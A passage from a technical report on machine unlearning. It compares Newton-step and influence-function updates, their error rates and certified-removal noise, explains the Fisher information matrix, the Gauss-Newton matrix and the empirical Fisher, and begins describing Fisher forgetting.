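| Distance from the Newton step to retraining | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Distance between the Newton step and the influence function | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + √k·d^(3/2))/n² |

These are nearly matching upper and lower bounds, so a better proof could not improve them by much.

A rough calculation explains the rates for random sets. One example's gradient has length about √d. The gradients of k random examples point in different directions, so their sum has length √(kd) rather than k√d. The total curvature is about n in every direction, so the step has length about √(kd)/n. The Newton step's error comes from the change in curvature along the step and is proportional to the square of the step's length, kd/n².

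The influence function has two further sources of error. Removing k of n examples lowers the curvature by a fraction k/n in every direction, and each removed example also lowers it along its own gradient by a fraction equal to its leverage, about d/n. The influence function uses the full Hessian, which includes neither reduction, so its step is too short by a fraction of about (k + d)/n. Multiplying this fraction by the length of the step gives the rate in the table.

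With d = 100, and again without constants, the errors in units of 1/n² are:

| k | Newton, random | Gap, random | Ratio | Newton, worst | Gap, worst | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,010 | 10.1 | 101 | 1,001 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,479 | 3.5 | 1,100 | 3,262 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2.0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.0 |

When the gap between the influence-function and Newton estimates is much larger than the Newton step's error, the gap roughly equals the influence function's error. The influence function is thus about ten times less accurate than the Newton step for a single deletion. The Newton step's advantage shrinks as more examples are removed, and for the worst set of 100 examples the rates no longer imply that it is more accurate. The gradients in such a set point the same way, which makes the step long, and the Newton step's error grows with the square of the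 step's length.

Both errors are small in this regime. With a million examples and 100 parameters, the influence function's estimate of the effect of a single deletion is off by about one part in 10,000, and the Newton step's by about one part in 100,000. Someone who only wants to explain a prediction can ignore the difference. It matters for certified removal, where the noise is proportional to the error, so an error ten times smaller allows a tenth of the noise. The difference also becomes visible when d is closer to n. By the same rough calculation, the influence function's error is about 10% at d = n/10. The theorem doesn't cover that case, although Rubinstein and Hopkins expect their general bound to stay close to the true error there.

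### Earlier evidence on groups

Experiments showed the pattern before anyone could prove it. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues removed groups of training examples from logistic regressions and compared the predicted effects with retraining. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) report that the predictions correlated strongly with the true effects but were typically too small, and that the Newton step was much more accurate. Koh and colleagues could not explain why the correlation held across so many datasets. Their theory contained a 1/λ³ term, and they noted that the penalties in their experiments were too weak for it to be informative.

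Correlation with retraining may be enough for explaining predictions, where only the ranking of groups matters, but it is not enough for deletion. An update that always makes half of the required change correlates perfectly with retraining, yet it leaves half of the group's effect in the model.

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added the next term of the expansion in the weight. Write q = k/n for the fraction removed and H_f for the Hessian over the forget set. Their estimate is

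θ̂ + [(1 − 2q)H⁻¹g + H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹g] / (1 − q)²

The factors of q appear because the weights of the retained examples rise as those of the group fall, which keeps the total weight constant. The product H_f H⁻¹g combines the curvature of each removed example with the gradients of all the others, so the estimate accounts for similarities within the group. If the group has exactly its share of the total curvature, H_f = qH, the formula equals the Newton step. When (2,8) is deleted in the three-point example, the formula gives three quarters of the needed change, compared with one third for the influence function. It requires one more linear solve with H but none with H_r.

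Basu and colleagues tested the second-order formula on logistic regressions, removing between 1.6% and 60% of the training data. On handwritten digits, when they removed more than 36% at random, its estimates almost always had at least a 40% higher correlation with the results of retraining than the first-order formula's. For small random groups, the two formulas performed similarly. When all the removed images came from the same class, the improvement was at least 15% at every group size, because such a group pulls the parameters in one direction. These percentages mainly compare correlations, so they don't measure how much of each group's effect an update would remove. On a small neural network, both formulas underestimated the effects and correlated only weakly with them.

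### Rescaled influence functions

The influence function is additive, meaning that its step for a group is the sum of the steps for the group's members. The second-order formula loses this property. With additive steps, a developer can compute and store one vector per training example, then answer any later request by adding the relevant vectors. The developer can also find the group with the largest predicted effect on some quantity just by sorting the examples on their individual effects. With a Newton step, every candidate group needs its own solve.

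Rubinstein and Hopkins keep additivity by summing the Newton steps for single deletions. With gᵢ and Hᵢ for the gradient and Hessian of example i, the rescaled influence function gives

θ̂ + Σ (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ

where the sum runs over the forget set. In least squares and logistic regression each term is H⁻¹gᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ is the example's leverage, so the extra computation is negligible.

Each term treats the other removed examples as if they were still in the data. Deleting (1,1) and (1,2) from the three-point example and retraining on (2,8) raises the parameter from 3.17 to 4. The influence function predicts 67% of this change, the rescaled version 80%, and the Newton step all of it.

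The shortfall is much worse for near-duplicates. If a least-squares model's data contain 100 copies of one record, each with a leverage of 0.009, the copies have a combined leverage of 0.9, and deleting them all requires ten times the influence-function step. Rescaling each copy's contribution using only its own leverage lengthens the step by less than 1%. This case matters for deletion because a person may well have contributed many similar records.

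Rubinstein and Hopkins exclude such cases by assuming that different examples interact weakly, as they usually do when the features are random and numerous. Their theorem would cover removing at most about 55 of the 100 copies. For least squares with random features and n larger than d by a constant factor, the rescaled estimate stays close to the Newton step as long as k is well below n/√d. An earlier guarantee for the ordinary influence function required k to be below about n/d². With 100 parameters, and ignoring constants, n/√d is a tenth of the data and n/d² is one ten-thousandth.

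They compared the three estimates on five tasks that involved classifying photographs, emails or sound recordings. For each task, they trained a lightly penalised logistic regression on fixed features, with 512 to 3,294 parameters and 1,600 to 9,600 training examples. They then removed 0.1% to 5% of the training set, either at random or in clusters of similar examples, and measured the change in test predictions, test loss and training loss. The rescaled estimates mostly agreed with both the Newton step and retraining, while the influence function usually predicted too small a change.

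In a further experiment on film reviews, with 512 parameters, the influence function was accurate when there were many more examples than parameters and became less accurate as the dataset shrank. In another, on photographs of dogs and fish, there were more parameters than examples, and the influence function was accurate only with a strong penalty. A strong penalty dominates the Hessian, so removing examples hardly changes it.

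These results suggest an answer to Koh and colleagues' question. If all examples have similar leverages, the factors 1/(1 − hᵢ) are similar too, and the influence function underestimates the effect of removing each group by roughly the same proportion. Its estimates therefore correlate with the true effects. If leverages vary between groups, the correlation can break down. When the task was to tell cats from dogs, for example, the influence function did not rank the groups correctly.

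The rescaled version was less accurate on the sound recordings and on the smallest samples of film reviews. It also corrects only for leverage, not for the overall loss of curvature when a large random group is removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins later proposed multiplying the sum by n/(n − k) as well, and proved that this brings it within about the Newton step's own error for random groups.

### One Newton step or two

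Suppose now that d grows in proportion to n, so there may be as many parameters as examples. Two papers with three authors in common reach opposite conclusions about whether one Newton step is enough for certified removal in this case. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, conclude that one step is too few even for a single deletion, and that two are enough for any fixed number of deletions. Pandey and colleagues conclude that one step is enough.

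Both papers reject Sekhari and colleagues' analysis for this setting, although that analysis also recommends one step. It treats the minimum curvature of each example's loss as a constant. When d is comparable to n, only the example's share of the penalty guarantees curvature in every direction, and that curvature is of order 1/n. The bound divides by the cube of the minimum curvature, and Zou and colleagues calculate that the bound then grows as k²n.

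The two papers prove the same bound on the distance r between one Newton step and retraining. Up to logarithmic factors, r is at most √(k³/n). Both assume a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty and scale the features so that an example's score θᵀx has a typical size of 1. The parameter vector then has length about √d. Their assumptions about the data are also similar, though Pandey and colleagues don't require exactly normal features. The disagreement doesn't come from the Newton step or its error bound.

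The two papers define certified removal differently. Both add noise after the Newton step, as Sekhari and colleagues do, but allow the guarantee to fail on a small fraction of datasets. Zou and colleagues require the probabilities of every set of models to agree within a factor e^ε, with no allowance δ for rare outcomes. Normal noise cannot satisfy this, because the ratio between two shifted normal densities grows without limit far from the centre. They instead use a multidimensional version of Laplace noise, whose density falls by a factor of e^ε over each distance r. Nearly all the volume in d dimensions is far from the centre, so the typical length of this noise is dr/ε.

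Pandey and colleagues define Gaussian certifiability as a limit on how well an observer can test whether a model went through a deletion. The test must be at least as hard as telling from a single draw whether a normal distribution with variance 1 has mean 0 or mean ε. Normal noise with standard deviation r/ε in each coordinate satisfies this in any number of dimensions, because only the component along the line between the two models helps the observer. This noise has a typical length of √d·r/ε, which is shorter than d·r/ε by a factor of √d.

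The table shows the consequences for one deletion with n = d = 10,000 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The trained parameter vector has a norm of about 100.

| Method | Newton error r | Length of the noise | Change in a new example's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, Laplace noise | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Two steps, Laplace noise | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One step, normal noise | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

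After one Newton step, the Laplace noise is as long as the parameter vector and changes scores by as much as their typical size. A second step reduces the error enough to make this noise harmless. Normal noise is already harmless after one step, but using it means accepting a small δ, as Guo and colleagues did. The number of steps needed therefore depends on whether the chosen definition of removal allows a small δ.

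However, the two guarantees differ in strength at the same ε. Under the stricter definition with ε = 1, an observer who starts undecided never becomes more than 73% sure that a deletion took place. Under Gaussian certifiability with ε = 1, the observer becomes more than 95% sure in about 0.7% of the cases where a deletion took place. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, this guarantee corresponds to ε of about 3.8 at δ = 0.0001. Bringing ε back to 1 at that δ takes at most 4.4 times as much Gaussian noise. The noise in the table's example would then have a length of at most 4.4, still far below 100.

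The claim that one step fails under the stricter definition also depends on the error bound being sharp. Zou and colleagues did not prove this, but their simulations support it. In penalised logistic regressions with up to 5,705 parameters, the error of one step fell as 1/√n, as in the bound, and the error of two steps fell as n^(−1.5), faster than the proven 1/n. Pandey and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise after one step at ε = 0.75, with 500 to 5,000 parameters and the same number of examples. With Laplace noise, the change in loss on new examples stayed level as the models grew, while with normal noise it fell roughly as 1/√d.

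The rates for logistic regression agree with these simulations, even though their proof requires d to be much smaller than √n. The parameter vector is longer by a factor of √d in the scaling used here, so the Newton error kd/n² becomes k/√n when d = n. This error is linear in k, as in the simulations, rather than growing as k^(3/2) as in the theorem. The same conversion gives an influence-function error of about √k, as large as the change from retraining. When d is comparable to n, more data therefore makes the Newton step more accurate but doesn't reduce the influence function's error relative to that change.

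For larger forget sets, Zou and colleagues calculate that three Newton steps suffice to meet their definition if k grows as n^0.2, and four if it grows as n^0.25. If k grows faster than n^(1/3), their proof doesn't guarantee that Newton's method converges quickly from the old parameters. In their experiments, retraining to convergence with Newton's method took between 4 and 20 steps, so stopping after one or two saves 50% to 90% of the computation.

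Choosing how much noise to add is still difficult in practice. The constants in the theorems can be too large to use, and finding the true worst-case error would require retraining without each possible forget set. Zou and colleagues instead retrained without each of 100 randomly chosen forget sets and scaled up the largest error they saw. Their simulations therefore test how the required noise grows with model size, but the noise they added has no proven guarantee.

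## What the Fisher information matrix measures and when it can replace the Hessian

A neural network's Hessian is too large to store, so most removal methods for networks instead invert the Fisher information matrix or an approximation to it. The Fisher matrix equals the Hessian in some models, and in others the difference depends on how well the model fits its data.

### How far the outputs move

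Suppose a model gives each possible label y of an input x a probability p(y|x), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Over n training inputs, the Fisher information matrix is

F = Σᵢ E[∇log p(y|xᵢ) ∇log p(y|xᵢ)ᵀ]

The expectation is over labels y drawn from the model's own predictions for xᵢ, so the training labels affect F only by changing the trained parameters.

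The model trained on eight "yes" and two "no" outcomes gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.2 for "yes" and −0.8 for "no", so each outcome contributes 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 to F. Ten outcomes give F = 1.6, and the Hessian is also 1.6.

F describes how much the model's predictions change when its parameters change. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q it is

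KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

with the sum over all possible outcomes y. This is the average amount by which log p exceeds log q when the outcomes come from p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Let p be the prediction at θ and q the prediction at θ + δ. Expanding log q to second order in δ gives

KL(p‖q) ≈ −δᵀE[∇log p] − ½ δᵀE[∇²log p]δ

The first expectation is zero. Multiplying the gradient of log p by p gives the gradient of p, and the probabilities add up to 1 at any θ, so their gradients add up to zero. For the second expectation, differentiating log p twice gives

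∇²log p = ∇²p/p − ∇log p ∇log pᵀ

The term ∇²p/p also averages to zero, because the second derivatives of the probabilities add up to zero as well. What remains is minus the Fisher information matrix. Summed over all the inputs, the divergence is therefore

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

Martens (2014) points out in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that swapping p and q leaves this second-order term unchanged, although the KL divergence is not symmetric.

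In the yes/no model, raising θ by 0.1 changes the prediction from 0.800 to 0.816. The formula gives a divergence of 0.00080 per outcome, and the exact value is 0.00078. When θ rises by 1, the formula gives 0.080 and the exact value is 0.065, so the approximation is accurate only for small changes.

If only parameter j changes, by an amount t, the divergence is about ½t²Fⱼⱼ. Changing a parameter with a large diagonal entry therefore changes the outputs a lot. Elastic weight consolidation uses the diagonal to keep a network from forgetting an old task while it learns a new one. It penalises the squared change in each parameter in proportion to that parameter's diagonal entry on the old data.

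The entries depend on the inputs. In a spam filter that uses logistic regression on word counts, the entry for a word's weight is the sum of p(1 − p) times the squared count over all emails, where p is the predicted probability of spam. If the word occurs once in each of 50 emails with p = 0.5 and nowhere else, the entry is 12.5. If p is 0.99 or 0.01 for those emails, the entry is about 0.5, and if no email contains the word, it is zero. The same parameter can therefore have a large entry on the forget set and a small one on the retained set.

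Using only the diagonal of F can also overstate how much a change in the weights affects predictions. If "Burkina" and "Faso" always occur together, raising one word's weight and lowering the other's by the same amount changes no prediction, yet both diagonal entries may be large. In the full matrix, the off-diagonal entries cancel them, so δᵀFδ is zero for this change δ.

### The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian

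To compare F with the Hessian, separate the model from the loss. Let f be the model's output for one example: the predicted number in regression, or the log-odds of "yes" in classification. The loss ℓ then depends on the parameters only through f. Its gradient is ℓ′∇f, and differentiating again gives

ℓ″ ∇f∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to f. Summing over the examples splits the Hessian into two parts, H = G + R. The first part, G, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It contains the curvature of the loss and treats the model as linear in its parameters. The residual part, R, contains the curvature of the model, weighted by the errors ℓ′.

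| Loss | ℓ′ | ℓ″ |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | f − y | 1 |
| Cross-entropy with two classes | p − y | p(1 − p) |

Cross-entropy is the usual name for the log-probability loss in classification, and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

For both losses, the Fisher information matrix F equals G. The gradient of the log-probability is −ℓ′∇f, so an example contributes E[(ℓ′)²]∇f∇fᵀ to F, where the expectation is over labels drawn from the model's predicted distribution. With cross-entropy, this expectation is the variance of a yes/no label, p(1 − p), which equals ℓ″. Squared error corresponds to a normal distribution with mean f and variance 1, so the expectation is 1, which also equals ℓ″. Martens proves that the equality holds for a wide class of distributions, as long as f is the parameter in which ℓ″ does not depend on the label. For cross-entropy, this means treating the conversion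 from log-odds to probabilities as part of the loss rather than the model.

In linear and logistic regression, f is θᵀx, so its second derivative with respect to θ is zero. R is therefore zero, and F, G and H are the same matrix. Computing F over the retained set gives exactly H_r, so F_r⁻¹g is exactly the Newton step. The earlier results on these models still hold if F replaces H.

For other models, R depends on the model's errors. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the largest stretch factor of H − G is at most β Σ|ℓ′|, where β bounds the curvature of the model's output. If the model fits every label perfectly, H and G are equal.

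A model with one parameter and the output f = θ² illustrates this. With one example, labelled 1, and half the squared error as the loss, G is 4θ² and R is 2(θ² − 1):

| θ | Prediction | G | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.21 | −1.40 | −0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.61 | −0.20 | 3.42 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

At θ = 0.95, G is within 6% of the Hessian. At 0.55 it even has the opposite sign.

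With cross-entropy, a good fit does less to bring the Gauss-Newton part, G, close to the full Hessian, because G shrinks along with the errors. Suppose f = θ² is the log-odds of the correct label. When the model's probability for that label rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the rest of the Hessian, R, shrinks from −0.02 to −0.002, but G also shrinks, from 0.18 to 0.028. R therefore only falls from 11% of G to 7%. This relative size matters more than the absolute size of R because an update inverts the matrix.

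In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested how much this gap matters in practice. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and computed influence estimates with the exact Hessian and with a series of increasingly crude replacements, starting with the Gauss-Newton matrix. To score the estimates, they retrained the networks on 100 random subsets, each containing half the data, with 50 random seeds per subset, and measured how well the estimates predicted the ranking of the results.

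In an eight-layer network trained for only 10 passes over the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 72% of the total loss of ranking quality. That share fell to 19% after 100 passes and 5% after 1,000. Most of the remaining loss came from the later simplifications, which make the Gauss-Newton matrix small enough to store. So the Gauss-Newton matrix was a good replacement for the Hessian in a network trained this long. Hong and colleagues warn that the result may not transfer to larger networks or other architectures.

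Contrary to a common belief, R does not vanish for networks whose units are piecewise linear, such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network has no curvature in the weights of any one layer, but its output contains products of weights from different layers, and these have non-zero mixed derivatives. Only the blocks of H and G that belong to single layers are therefore equal.

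### No negative eigenvalues, and only first derivatives

For any δ, the product δᵀFδ is a sum of expected squares, so F has no negative eigenvalues, whereas the Hessian of a neural network can have many. At θ = 0.55 in the table above, Newton's method divides the gradient by a Hessian of −0.185 and moves θ to −3.6, where the prediction is 12.9 instead of 1. Dividing the gradient by G moves θ to 1.18, where the prediction is 1.40.

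Negative curvature can also make the influence-function update improve the model's fit to the examples it is meant to remove. To first order, the update changes the loss on the forget set by gᵀH⁻¹g. If all the eigenvalues of H are positive, this change is positive, so the loss rises, as expected when removing examples the model had learned. If some are negative, the loss may fall. With F in place of H, the first-order change can't be negative.

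F can still have zero eigenvalues. Each training example adds at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the model has outputs, so a network with ten outputs and 10,000 training examples has at most 100,000 of them. If the network has a million parameters, at least 900,000 eigenvalues are zero, and F can't be inverted without damping.

The Fisher information matrix is also easier to compute with. Methods that solve for F⁻¹g need only products of F with a vector v, which for a single output are

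Fv = Σᵢ ∇fᵢ · ℓ″ᵢ · (∇fᵢᵀv)

The factor in brackets is the rate at which the output changes as the parameters move along v, and one forward pass through the model computes it. Multiplying it by ℓ″ is trivial. One backward pass then multiplies the result by ∇f, so the whole calculation uses only first derivatives of the model.

Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, use this to speed up influence estimates. Without a penalty, their update for a deletion is

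θ̂ + F⁻¹g

with F over all n examples. They call the Hessian version of this formula a Newton step, but it is the influence-function update, because it keeps the curvature of the removed examples. In a linear or logistic regression their update is therefore identical to the influence function, including its error for high-leverage points.

For other models, an identity shows what the replacement adds:

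F⁻¹g − H⁻¹g = F⁻¹R(H⁻¹g)

The extra error is the influence-function step multiplied by F⁻¹R. Both F and R are sums over the training set, so more data of the same kind does not make F⁻¹R small. Lev and Wilson's error bound for strongly convex losses also has a term that shrinks only as 1/n, like the step itself. This term is proportional to the average training error, and the other two terms shrink as 1/n². They use the bound to set the noise for certified removal, so a model that fits its data poorly needs much more noise with F than with H.

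By their count, a product with F takes about as much computation as three evaluations of the model, and a product with H about four. In tests on photographs of planes and cars, the Fisher version took 283 seconds and the Hessian version 311 for a small network. For ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, they took 638 and 1,501 seconds. The two versions picked out the same influential training images, and their scores differed by less than 20% of the largest score, but neither was compared with retraining.

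In another test, Lev and Wilson estimated the loss of a very wide two-layer network on new data by removing 6,000 of its roughly 32,000 training examples and computing the loss on them. The Fisher estimate followed the test loss as training went on, while the Hessian estimate was far off. This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found the exact Hessian more accurate, especially early in training. The results probably differ because the two groups inverted the matrix differently. Lev and Wilson used the same kind of series as Koh and Liang, and that series diverges along any direction of negative curvature. Hong and colleagues computed all the eigenvalues, discarded those near zero and inverted the rest, which is feasible only for small networks. The Hessian's negative curvature may therefore hold useful information that the usual methods for large models can't extract.

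Current work on influence functions mostly accepts this tradeoff. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes the Gauss-Newton matrix as the standard replacement for a network's Hessian, because the Hessian is intractable and may have eigenvalues that aren't positive.

### The empirical Fisher

Many programs compute a different matrix under the same name. They take the gradient of the log-probability for each training label and add up the outer products:

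F̃ = Σᵢ ∇log p(yᵢ|xᵢ) ∇log p(yᵢ|xᵢ)ᵀ

This is the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues stress that, despite its name, it isn't an estimate of F from samples, because the labels yᵢ come from the data and not from the model's predictions. Some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that this report calls F.

In the full yes/no data the two matrices happen to agree. Eight "yes" outcomes contribute 0.2² each and two "no" outcomes 0.8² each, so F̃ = 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.6. The reason is that the model predicts 80% "yes" and exactly 80% of the labels are "yes". Removing a "no" breaks the match:

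| Matrix over the nine retained outcomes | Value | Step | New parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher information matrix | 9 × 0.16 = 1.44 | 0.8/1.44 = 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Empirical Fisher | 8 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.96 | 0.8/0.96 = 0.83 | 2.22 |

Retraining gives 2.08. The empirical Fisher overshoots this value by about as much as the Newton step undershoots it, so it is only by luck that the two are about equally accurate here.

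When a classifier is confident and correct, F̃ can be much smaller than F. Suppose a logistic regression gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. Each example then contributes 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 times xxᵀ to F, but only 0.01² = 0.0001 times xxᵀ to F̃. The ratio is the same for every example, so F is 99 times F̃, and inverting F̃ instead of F makes the deletion step 99 times too long. At a probability of 0.999, the factor is 999. Damping can hide the problem by keeping the inverse small, but if the damping is much larger than F̃, the update is just g multiplied by a constant, and the curvature no longer affects it.

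Least squares shows the same fault in a different way. There F is Σxxᵀ, which is the Hessian, while F̃ weights each example by its squared residual. If we delete the last of the earlier points (1,1), (1,2) and (2,8), the retained F is 2 and gives the exact change of −1.67. The retained residuals are 13/6 and 7/6 in size, so F̃ is 6.06 and gives a change of −0.55, a third of the exact change.

The step computed with F̃ also depends on the units of the labels. If every label is ten times as large, the required change is −16.7, but the gradient grows tenfold and F̃ a hundredfold, so the step shrinks to −0.055. If every label is a tenth as large, the required change is −0.167 and the step is −5.5. Using F gives the exact answer in every case. Rescaling the loss by an estimate of the label noise would remove this dependence, but the examples would still have the wrong weights relative to one another.

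Kunstner and colleagues found such distortions in training too. They compared F and F̃ in natural gradient descent, a training method that multiplies each gradient by F⁻¹. On a simple linear regression with 1,000 points, F led straight towards the minimum, while F̃ bent the paths so much that the updates were worse than those of ordinary gradient descent. They also tested three standard datasets. The steps with F̃ were adequate on one and had the wrong length on another. On the third, a regression of house prices, they sometimes pointed almost opposite to the steps with F.

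### Two arguments for the empirical Fisher

F̃ is formally a Gauss-Newton matrix, and some researchers justify it on that basis. The Gauss-Newton formula yields F̃ if the model includes everything up to the predicted probability and the loss is only the final logarithm. But the formula is useful because the part of the Hessian it drops vanishes when the model fits the data. With this split, that part doesn't vanish, because the derivative of the logarithm is never zero. In a regression, for example, F̃ goes to zero as the fit improves, while the Hessian does not.

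A more common argument is that F̃ approaches F once the model fits the data well. Kunstner and colleagues show that this requires a model that can express the true probabilities of the labels and enough data to find them, and that good accuracy doesn't guarantee either. They fitted logistic regressions to artificial data from two classes. When the classes had the same spread, as logistic regression assumes, F̃ matched F at the minimum although accuracy was only 73%. When the spreads differed, accuracy was at least 85%, but F̃ was a poor approximation, and more data would not have helped. Large networks can express almost any probabilities, but they usually lack enough data to find the true ones. They fit their training labels almost perfectly, as in the example with 0.99.

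### Why it often works anyway

Many methods use the empirical Fisher successfully. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) cites the criticism by Kunstner and colleagues but maintains that the matrix "remains practical for continual learning", which means learning new things without forgetting old ones. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) calls the empirical Fisher an effective approximation of the Hessian in practice and uses it to cut storage from order d² to order d.

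The most direct test comes from van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, who ran elastic weight consolidation with several versions of the diagonal. A network learned to classify ten kinds of small photographs in five tasks of two classes each. The results are averages over 30 runs, each version with its best penalty strength:

| Diagonal used in the penalty | Final accuracy | Training time |
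|---|---|---|
| Fisher, exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Fisher, exact, 500 examples per task | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Fisher, one sampled label per example | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical Fisher | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Empirical Fisher, gradients added in batches before squaring | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 s |

The empirical Fisher lost less than two percentage points and kept most of the benefit. On an easier task with handwritten digits, all versions reached about 99%. But the best penalty strength differed greatly between versions. On the digits, the best penalty was orders of magnitude stronger for the batched version than for the exact one.

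The tuned penalty explains much of this success. If F̃ is 99 times too small everywhere, multiplying the penalty by 99 corrects it completely, and a search over penalty strengths will find that factor. A deletion update with a tunable step size can benefit in the same way, if the developer has something to tune it against. A certificate can't be tuned this way, because its noise must cover the actual distance from retraining. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* acknowledges that its guarantees require F̃ and the Hessian to coincide in certain regimes. The confident classifier doesn't meet this requirement, even though its loss is convex.

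Kunstner and colleagues offer another possible explanation for the success of F̃ in training, though they say it still needs study. Methods that use F̃ may work by adapting to noise in the gradient rather than by capturing curvature. Training usually estimates the gradient from a few random examples at a time, and up to a constant, F̃ is the average outer product of these noisy estimates with themselves. Dividing by F̃ shortens the steps in directions where the estimates vary most. This explanation gives little support to using F̃ in a deletion update, which takes one step with an exactly computed g that has no sampling noise.

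The batched version in the table is even further from F, because positive and negative gradients cancel before squaring. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) in effect treats the whole dataset as one batch when it derives the diagonal Fisher. The derivation starts from the average squared gradient over the data and ends with the square of the gradient of the whole dataset's loss. In the yes/no model, the ten gradients add up to zero at θ̂, so this formula gives 0 over the full training data, while the Fisher information matrix is 1.6.

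### Sampling the labels

Estimating F doesn't have to take longer than computing F̃. Kunstner and colleagues recommend sampling one label per example from the model's predicted distribution and using its gradient in place of the training label's. The code is almost the same, and the result equals F on average. Using the most probable label instead of a random one does not work. With squared error, for example, the most probable value is the prediction itself, so every gradient is zero.

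For a confident model, however, one draw per example gives a noisy estimate. In the example with 0.99, a draw produces the wrong label once in a hundred times, and its squared gradient is then 0.98 instead of 0.0001. These rare draws supply 99% of F, so an estimate from 500 such examples depends mostly on about five draws. This noise may be why van de Ven got slightly better results from 500 examples with the exact expectation than from all the examples with one sampled label each. The exact expectation weights the squared gradient for every possible label by that label's probability. This is practical with two or ten classes, but a language model has tens of thousands of possible labels for each word.

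## Fisher forgetting: adding noise where the retained data are insensitive

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) used the Fisher information matrix to remove training images from deep networks. Their method, known as Fisher forgetting, adds random noise to every parameter, and adds the most to those whose changes least affect predictions on the retained set.

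### Protecting against every readout function

Deleting a class from a classifier's outputs hides the class from users, but the weights still depend on its training images, and someone with access to the weights could exploit this. Golatkar and colleagues therefore want to protect against every readout function, their term for any function that an attacker might compute from the weights. Examples are the model's confidence on a deleted image and the time it takes to relearn that image.

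Let P be the distribution of the parameters after training on all the data and applying the removal method. Let Q be a distribution that depends only on the retained set, such as the distribution of retrained parameters with added noise. If P and Q are identical, an attacker who applies a readout function to the parameters learns nothing about the forget set beyond what the retained set reveals. Otherwise, the KL divergence between them limits what the attacker can learn, because applying the same function to samples from both distributions never increases it.

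Enough noise brings the divergence as close to zero as desired, but it also ruins the model. The method therefore minimises

E[L_r(θ)] + λ · KL(P‖Q)

where the expectation is over the noise, and λ sets how much retained loss the developer accepts in return for removing more information. Golatkar and colleagues call this objective the forgetting Lagrangian.

### A Newton step plus noise

Training a network twice on the same data usually gives different parameters, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. This makes P and Q hard to compute. Golatkar and colleagues get an upper bound by comparing runs that share a random seed. Suppose the removal method moves the parameters from θ̂ to h and adds normal noise with covariance Σ. If θ_r is the retrained model from the same seed, with the same kind of noise added, then

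KL(P‖Q) ≤ ½ (h − θ_r)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − θ_r)

averaged over seeds. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. With a single parameter, a gap of one standard deviation of the noise gives half a nat, and a gap of ten gives 50 nats. The method can lower the bound by closing the gap, by adding noise along it, or both.

If the loss is quadratic, moving the weights can close the gap to the retrained model completely. For a model trained to its minimum, the Newton step, θ̂ + H_r⁻¹g, does this. If training stopped early, the retrained model would also have stopped early, and the Newton step goes too far. In the three-point example, suppose gradient descent starts at zero and takes very small steps. By the time θ reaches 3.01 on all three points, a run without (2,8) would have reached only 0.95. A Newton step with the actual retained gradient goes to 1.5. The formula of Golatkar and colleagues gives 0.95,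 because it runs the quadratic training backwards to its starting point and then forwards on the retained loss.

Real losses aren't quadratic, so some error remains after the step, and the noise has to hide it. Consider one direction in which this error has variance σ² and the retained loss has curvature c. Noise with variance s raises the expected loss by cs/2 and leaves σ²/(2s) nats. The sum cs/2 + λσ²/(2s) is smallest at s = σ√(λ/c), so the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to c^(−1/4). A direction with 10,000 times less curvature gets ten times as much noise. If the error is equally large in every direction, the whole update is

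θ̂ + H_r⁻¹g + (λσ²)^(1/4) H_r^(−1/4) z

where z is a vector of independent standard normal draws. This is the noisy Newton step.

Golatkar and colleagues first tested the approach on a small logistic regression, removing one of the two clusters of points that made up a class. They trained the model 100 times with different seeds to estimate the distributions with and without the cluster. After the update, the two distributions overlapped almost completely, with less than 1 nat of information left. They stopped training after ten passes over the data, so they needed the version of the update that accounts for training time.

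### Why the deep-network version drops the step

For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix and kept only its diagonal, because the full matrix was too large to store. They found the diagonal too inaccurate for the Newton step but good enough to shape the noise.

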